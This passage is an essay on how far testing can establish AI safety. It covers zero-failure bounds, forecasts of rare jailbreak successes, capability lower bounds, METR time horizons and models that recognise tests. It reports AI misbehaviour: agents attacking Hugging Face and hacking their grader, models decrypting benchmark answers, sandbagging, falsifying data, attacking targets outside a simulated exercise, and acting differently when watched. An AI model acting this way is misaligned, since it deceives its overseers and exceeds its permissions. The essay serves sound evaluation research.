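When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours of testing justify only even odds that the next thousand will be clean. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one example, someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to expect the million before starting.

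Fixing bugs as they appear does little to change this, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long clean run before they can trust it. The same presumably applies when a developer retrains a model after a red team breaks it, since retraining may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

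Testing two layers of protection separately and multiplying their failure rates works only if the layers fail independently. If the accountancy firm's agent leaks on 1 task in 1,000, and a filter independently misses 1 leak in 1,000, the pair should let through a leak on one task in a million. Testing each layer takes about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in all, instead of the 3 million needed to test the pair directly. But layers may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million inputs through 27 separately written versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and an email disguised well enough to fool the agent may also fool the filter. A modest test of the pair can't show that the layers fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, testers could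 watch for a century without seeing a joint failure and still underestimate the failure rate by a factor of over 300.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, applies the same zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

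Strigini's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contribution to a mailing-list debate, defended this calculation. A critic in the thread replied that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, rather than a fleet of only 100, could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The critic is right that a larger fleet would shorten the testing, and one company has since come close to the smaller target. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so much of the evidence came after the service was already in use.

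Those miles included some failures. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. This is strong evidence, partly because serious injuries are more common than deaths and so can be measured over fewer miles. But the human figures cover only surface streets. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on a highway, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company said that nobody was hurt. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles because Waymo's software and cars keep changing.

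In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people kept citing them for a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, which they had never proposed. How much testing can establish depends on the system and on whether the tester has "sufficient funds", and much cheaper computing had already extended it. This fits the incentive explanation better than the idea of a limit in principle. But they added that once testing becomes cheap, other doubts matter more, such as whether the testers' equipment and grading are trustworthy.

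### What the formula takes for granted

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that more data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. The zero-failure bound depends on several conditions, and running more tests does not guarantee that they hold.

The test tasks have to be a random sample of real use. Suppose the agent leaks in response to 1 in 10 fraudulent emails, and that 1% of the firm's real emails are fraudulent but only 0.01% of the test emails imitate them. The leak rate is then 1 in 1,000 in real use and 1 in 100,000 in the tests. A run of 30,000 tests has about a 74% chance of showing no leaks, and the firm would then announce a rate below 1 in 10,000, when the real rate is at least ten times higher. Buying more tests from the same source would make the firm more certain of the leak rate on test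 emails, not on real ones. Spending the money on collecting realistic tasks does help, for instance through a trial with real clients.

The trials also have to be *independent*. Testers often produce large suites by changing the names and dates in a few templates. If 30,000 tests come from 300 templates, and all versions of a template pass or fail together, the firm has only 300 independent trials and its bound is 1 in 100.

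The bound also requires *correct grading*. If the grader misses half of all leaks at random, the firm needs twice as many tests to make the same claim. If it always misses paraphrased leaks, no number of tests can limit how often those occur. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 clean answers would also raise about 300 false alarms in a run of 3 million, and someone would have to read them all. Money can largely buy better grading, at least where experts agree on what counts as a failure.

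Another condition is that *no adversary chooses the inputs*. A fraudster tries different wordings until one works, then reuses it and perhaps sells it. If one wording in a billion extracts client records, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it could succeed every time. So even the $300 billion cell in the table would not support a claim about determined attackers. Testers can hire their own attackers, but that measures how hard those people found it to break the model, and the 3/p formula no longer applies.

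Finally, the system has to *behave the same way in the test as in use*. This condition can fail after an update, or if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong for cars, but he still finds the calculation useful because it gives the best case. If a company's evidence would be too weak even with every assumption met, we can conclude that its claim is overconfident without arguing about the details.

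### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If testers can't run enough trials to see a rare failure, they can try to predict it from near misses. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to do this.

A single answer from a model either contains the forbidden content or doesn't. But models generate text partly at random, so a query that the model refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two queries that both failed in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and that extra information makes a forecast possible.

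The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, say 1,000 queries.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest p, convert each into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against how rare such a query is in the set, on a logarithmic scale. According to a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, the points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions.
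3. Extend the line to estimate the worst query in a much larger set.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 succeeds with probability e^-8, or about 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds with probability e^-4, or about 2%. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about 14% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 37% of the time. A tester who saw only refusals in the first 100 queries would have had no warning of this.

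Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this test, the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). Underestimating the risk is the dangerous kind of error, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

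Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate in a single pass through the model. In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. But at 100 answers per query, a 1,000-query test set requires as many answers as 100,000 ordinary tests, so the method loses much of its efficiency. The single-pass method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many outside testers don't have.

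The forecasts also have limits that access would not remove. They are based on ten queries, so an unlucky test set can make them inaccurate. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, because checking forecasts against millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that range, but Butler and Finelli had warned against this kind of extrapolation, since a statistical model that works for moderately rare failures may not work for extremely rare ones. There might also be no warning of a failure that happens only with a hidden trigger, because ordinary queries would show no near misses.

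The method also relies on some of the assumptions behind the zero-failure bound, namely that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Forecasting can help a developer anticipate rare failures with fewer tests, but the developer still has to know what real use will look like.

### Inferring from tested to untested inputs

Some researchers think that tests of neural networks give no basis for any such prediction. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, begin with car crash tests. Engineers know that force equals mass times acceleration, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them in similar crashes at lower speeds. This causal theory connects the tested case to the untested ones. Drug regulators similarly use biology to decide which patients a trial must include.

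Deep learning has no such theory. A network learns whatever correlations improve its results in training, and nobody knows which of them produce a given answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's benchmark, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses anything with "help" in it would get a perfect score but still answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size predicts future behaviour. They think full disclosure of the training data and the network's design would not fix this, so they want mandatory human oversight for high-risk uses.

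This goes too far, because random sampling works without a causal theory. A pollster can estimate an election result without understanding why people vote as they do. The zero-failure bound also holds for any system, including the toy one. If 1 in 1,000 real requests asks for something dangerous without using the word "help", then 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use have a 95% chance of including at least one. The benchmark in the example failed because somebody wrote its six requests by hand instead of sampling them from real use.

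Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark, the model comes to rely on quirks of that benchmark, even if its questions are secret. This is a good objection to famous benchmarks that companies use repeatedly, but a much weaker one to a fresh sample that testers draw after the developer has frozen the model and use only once.

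The problem predates deep learning. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that ordinary software also lacks the continuity engineers rely on elsewhere. A bridge that holds ten lorries will hold nine, but a program can handle a million inputs and fail on the next because of an odd combination of events. But software engineers can at least read the code and sometimes prove things about it.

An important part of the argument still holds. A random sample supports a claim about the average over a population of requests, while the crash test supports a claim about every lower speed, including untested ones. Without a causal theory, testers have no basis for applying their result when the population of requests changes. It does change, because people find new uses for a more capable model and attackers look for requests that nobody has made before.

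The accountancy firm could freeze its agent and run it once on a random sample of last quarter's email. If the agent leaked nothing, the partners could calculate a valid upper limit on how often it would leak when handling similar email. That limit would not apply to email from a fraudster who starts writing next week.

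## Do today's evaluations measure what they are meant to measure?

A random sample of last quarter's email closely resembles the work the accountancy firm's agent will do. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rely on proxies instead, so testers also have to argue that the score reflects the ability itself.

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from people's answers. Suppose the accountancy firm buys a "confidentiality test" of 500 multiple-choice questions about data-protection law. An agent could answer every question correctly and still attach the wrong client's file to an email. The test measures legal knowledge, so its name would mislead the partners.

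*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) looked for this kind of problem in 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Its 29 expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure properties that researchers define vaguely or disagree about, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Without them, a ranking may be mostly noise. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a rival that scores 82% may be no better.

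Many of these faults are easy to fix. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for benchmark builders, and adding an error bar takes almost no work or money. Lack of knowledge or money doesn't explain why so few researchers add one. Presumably conferences accept papers without them. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so developers' private tests for dangerous capabilities may be better or worse, and outsiders usually can't check.

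Psychologists also assess construct validity by comparing tests with one another. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should agree less (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A biology test and a poetry test may therefore rank models in the same order, and a high score on a "bioweapons" benchmark may reflect little more than general ability.

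An agent can also make a score misleading by hacking into the grader. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. An agent that succeeded could get full marks in any subject, so its score would not measure its ability in that subject.

### Why capability tests give only a lower bound

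Even a test with good construct validity answers only half of the question. Suppose testers try several ways of eliciting an ability, using different prompts, tools and computing budgets. Write s(m) for the model's score under method m. What the model can do is its highest score under any method, including methods nobody has invented yet:

C = max s(m), over all possible m.

The testers see only the best score among the methods they tried, which can't be higher than C. Trying another method can only raise that score or leave it unchanged. So, leaving luck aside, a capability evaluation shows that a model can do at least as well as its best score.

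*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more thorough testing can't turn this lower bound into an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything. Its best example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common kind of memory bug. The model succeeded on 5% of the bugs in the original benchmark. When another team gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

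Models can also learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails at every step of a dangerous task might look safe but learn what it lacks from a few pages of text.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people. If only human attackers matter, testers need to find better methods than any attacker will, but they don't need to know C. Developers can give them an advantage by providing a version of the model without refusal training, or by letting them train the model further on dangerous tasks. This advantage lasts only while attackers can't steal the model's weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers could keep out a determined state.

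Such a comparison doesn't help with a model that acts on its own initiative. The model may use abilities that the testers never found, or it may deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Further training can bring out a hidden skill if people can supply examples of it, but they can't supply examples of a hacking technique that no human has discovered.

They also doubt that tests of today's model can give warning about the next one. Several companies base their safety frameworks on the assumption that a milder "precursor" ability will appear well before the dangerous one, leaving time to prepare. If a single improvement in elicitation brought out both abilities at once, the companies would have no warning.

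### How well the argument has held up

Barnett and Thiergart present these limits as fundamental "within the current paradigm", meaning the measurement of capabilities from observed behaviour. Their claim is therefore about immature science, since a method that read a model's abilities from its internal workings might not have these limits.

Later evidence mostly supports them. In the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, performance was still rising at the largest budget, so testers in 2026 had the same problem as testers in 2024, at much greater expense. The Hugging Face incident also fits their worry about autonomous systems. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. A test designer who lists in advance the abilities to look for would have had trouble anticipating that.

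But tests can provide strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Nobody seriously thinks that a language model from 2019 could run a major cyberattack with the right prompt. When a model keeps failing at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, whatever the testers try, they can reasonably infer that it lacks the ability. This inference depends on a safety margin. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about fourteenfold, so a score of 5% on realistic attacks left too little margin, while a score of zero on beginners' exercises might have left enough. But testers have only a short record of past surprises from which to judge how large the margin should be.

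The larger difficulty in 2026 is that frontier models no longer fail at the easy tasks.

### Saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. When models still failed quick quizzes on laboratory methods, their failures were decent evidence that they couldn't help a beginner much. Once a model passes every quick test, testers can no longer use the results to argue that the risk is low. They can't conclude that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

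A pass on the same quiz can become almost uninformative as more harmless models become able to pass it. Suppose any dangerous model would pass, and testers think a particular model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If only 5% of harmless models could pass, then by Bayes' rule a pass would raise that chance to 83%. If general progress has made 90% of harmless models able to pass, a pass would raise it only to about 22%.

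When models score near the maximum on a quiz, testers can replace it with a harder test, which usually takes longer to run and costs more to grade. In biology, the harder test can be a laboratory trial, like the one Anthropic supported. In software, METR has made the best-known attempt to keep tests hard enough to challenge new models.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit, grades tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR:

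1. times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software;
2. runs the model on the same tasks;
3. fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time.

The curve has the form

odds of success = (h / t)^k,

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. As an invented example, take h = 24 hours and k = 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of six-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A model with a "24-hour horizon" is therefore far from being a dependable worker for a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an 80% horizon as well as the 50% one. For dangerous capabilities the 50% figure may be the more relevant, since an attacker can often try again.

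A scale of human time has no upper limit, because someone can always set a longer task, but in practice METR runs out of long tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By early March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

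A calculation shows why the intervals become so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten 16-hour tasks, that k is 1, and that a model completes eight of them. The best estimate of its horizon is 64 hours. But eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, and so with a horizon from about 13 to 620 hours. If the model completes all ten, the data imply a horizon of at least 36 hours, with no upper limit. With 40 tasks and 32 successes, the range shrinks to 29 to 160 hours.

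### METR's November 2026 update

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR had too few hard tasks, so it built harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original paper. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

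The update also includes tasks whose results require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics, and nobody can automatically check whether an evaluation is good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and said the poor results on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

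This matters because having models design good evaluations would be the obvious way for evaluation to keep pace with AI. For now, the people who design METR's evaluations can't hand that work to a model, but this could change soon, since models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

### What more money would fix

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) separates the need for more tasks from the uncertainties that come from the analysis. A shortage of tasks is largely a matter of cost. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 40 tasks, the total would be $192,000 for 16-hour tasks, $1.9 million for tasks that take a working month (160 hours), and $24 million for tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). A non-profit might struggle to pay $24 million, but a frontier developer could afford it.

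The time needed to measure long tasks is a harder problem. Timing a person on a year-long task takes a year, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, model horizons grow about tenfold in that year. Starting from 27 hours, they would pass a working month in about nine months and a working year in under two years, if the trend held. METR could have experts estimate the longest times instead of measuring them, but that would make the scale less reliable at the lengths that matter for the best models. Cotra notes that the long tasks in the old suite already relied more often on guesses.

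Choices of method are another source of error. METR (2026) listed several in a January note on the limits of its measurements, and an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimated the effect of some of them.

| Source of error | Effect on measured horizons | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in how METR fitted the curve | Fixing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% | METR |
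| Different conventions for counting human time | Can shift horizons by more than 1.25 times | METR |
| Leaving out people's failed attempts | Counting them raises horizons by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | Shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

More attempts per task would reduce some of these errors, but wouldn't settle which people should set the standard. METR hired skilled professionals but acknowledges that top engineers at AI companies would be faster. Failed attempts are also ambiguous. METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after ten hours may well have shown that the task takes longer than that.

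The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, that bias might not cancel, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, and METR could easily resolve the doubt by releasing it.

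A steady trend partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism about forecasting. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although the harder suite makes the comparison rough. But safety frameworks depend on knowing when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill, and nobody has shown that such a trend can predict this.

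### Human time and real work

A time horizon has construct validity only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. He estimated the relationship from the data instead of assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and beyond that difficulty rises steadily. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

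The horizons' implications for work outside the test are less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derived from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from his method, since he converted scores on a general benchmark index into METR-style horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Errors in human timing could explain a factor of about two, but hardly 33. Much of the rest probably arises because real work is messier than the test tasks, a limitation that METR itself lists.

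The amount by which a test overstates what models can do in practice probably varies between kinds of work, so a test that may seem cautious for a safety claim could be less cautious for some kinds than for others. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, so it resembles METR's tasks more than running a research project does. A regulator who discounted all horizons by a factor of 33 might therefore badly underestimate a model's hacking ability.

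### Could evaluation improve within two years?

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow the growth in capabilities. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Evaluations would also have to improve in that time, because his plan relies on outside evaluators to confirm that companies have aligned and safeguarded their models.

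His main reason is that current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone significantly, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a good argument for expecting faster progress than in the past. It supports claims about future models only if those models fail in similar ways, and Barnett and Thiergart distrust that kind of inference.

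Amodei's hopes probably depend on the slowdown happening. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet, so by his own estimates the danger may arrive before the improvements do. A slowdown would also help evaluators. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years, from 27 hours to some 2,700, or more than a working year. If the doubling time went back to seven months, they would reach only about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. METR could plausibly time people on tasks of seven weeks, but models would have moved on before it could finish timing them on tasks of more than a year.

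Graders would also need a reliable way to score open-ended work, either by paying many more experts or by training models whose judgement those experts trust. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected suggest that models don't yet have that judgement, though much could change in two years at the current pace. Researchers would also have to find out how scores relate to real-world harm by following up test results with slower studies of what people and agents actually do.

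None of this would provide an upper bound on a model's abilities. As long as testers rely on behaviour, someone could find a better elicitation method next month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing. If researchers learned to recognise an ability inside a network before anyone had elicited it, they could begin to argue that an ability is absent, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument would be much weaker. More funding would make such a discovery more likely, but nobody can plan to have it in two years, as they could with a larger set of tasks.

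## What can be learned from a model that recognises it is being tested?

Testers who can't find the upper limit of a model's abilities can still observe how it uses the abilities it has shown. Suppose the accountancy firm poses as an invented client and asks its agent for another client's tax return, and the agent refuses. The refusal is good evidence of how the agent will treat a fraudster if it took the request to be real, but if it recognised the test, the refusal mainly shows that it can identify the response the firm wants.

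Evaluation awareness matters less for most capability evaluations than for propensity evaluations. A propensity evaluation measures what a model chooses to do, and the model's belief that someone is watching can influence that choice. But a model that proves a hard theorem in a test can prove hard theorems, whether or not it knew about the test. Capability results can still mislead, because a model may deliberately do badly or use what it knows about a benchmark to get round the task. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web and decrypted the benchmark's answers, so its success in those cases didn't measure its skill at searching.

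### How often models recognise tests

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine frontier models in that study scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on agent tasks.

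Li and colleagues gave 12 models a newer set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The measurement was sensitive to details. Using a fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and every model that judged the conversations rated those with one Claude model as the most realistic. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore mean little.

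Asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives something like an upper limit on its awareness, because it may spot a test when asked but never consider the question while working. Searching its chain of thought for remarks about being tested gives a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Such remarks have become common. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

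The upper and lower limits can be far apart. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Some of the transcripts came from tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers don't want. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified 99.99% of these transcripts as tests, but its reasoning had mentioned being tested in only 26.8% of them. For real conversations, the two figures were 5.38% and 0.018%.

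Developers now report how often their models show awareness of being tested in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Apollo Research, which found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. For GPT-5.5, the figure at the very high setting was 27.7%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI then found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Mowshowitz expects that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course.

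However, the rates don't rise with every release. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo's figure was 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo's other figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%, which shows how much a rate can vary with the model version and test conditions.

### Why a pass may barely change the odds

A clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have been less likely to produce it. Bayes' rule puts this as

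odds of unsafe after a pass = odds before × P(pass if unsafe) / P(pass if safe).

Suppose the firm's partners think there is a 20% chance that their agent is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. A safe agent would pass every test. An unsafe one would leak on 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, but never on a task it recognises as a test. The firm runs 100 tests and sees no leaks.

| Share of tests an unsafe agent recognises | Tests that could catch it | Chance that it passes all 100 | Chance that the agent is unsafe, after the pass |
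|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 27% | 73 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 95% | 19% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 20% |

If an unsafe agent recognises every test, both kinds of agent are certain to pass, so the partners' estimate stays at 20%. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't change that. The 27% row is close to the rate at which GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the scheming tests, and the last row is close to the rate at which it identified them when asked. The same clean result could be strong evidence or almost no evidence, depending on which rate is closer to how often the model actually recognises tests.

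In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate roughly 200 times lower. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo's reasons were the model's high rates of awareness that it was being tested and the short, three-day testing period.

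Failures also become harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise, and the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its surroundings are simulated, the failures are much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models went out of bounds after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. A model that does harm only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if that belief can be mistaken.

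### When awareness changes behaviour

The unsafe agent in the table behaves differently when it recognises a test. Another model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere, and its results would be as informative as if it had recognised none. Researchers therefore have to measure how awareness affects behaviour as well as how often it occurs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

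Test awareness doesn't always make models look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

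A small experiment on Anthropic's models seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so the author calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as that it is a test.

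If purpose is what matters, the shares in the table should count only the tests whose purpose the agent has guessed. Many existing tests would then be more informative than the highest awareness rates suggest, but standard tests for well-known kinds of misbehaviour would be particularly weak, since their purpose is easiest to guess.

### Tests built from real use

Testers can make a test look like ordinary work by building it from records of ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They then had a new model write the next reply and checked the replies for misbehaviour. For the accountancy firm, this would mean replaying last quarter's email up to the point where the agent has to respond.

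GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.12% and 5.38%), but it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests that way. Across three model releases, the rates of misbehaviour predicted from the replays correlated strongly with the rates after release. In the 13 cases where the frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts.

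But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. In one case, the researchers predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could probably fix much of the problem.

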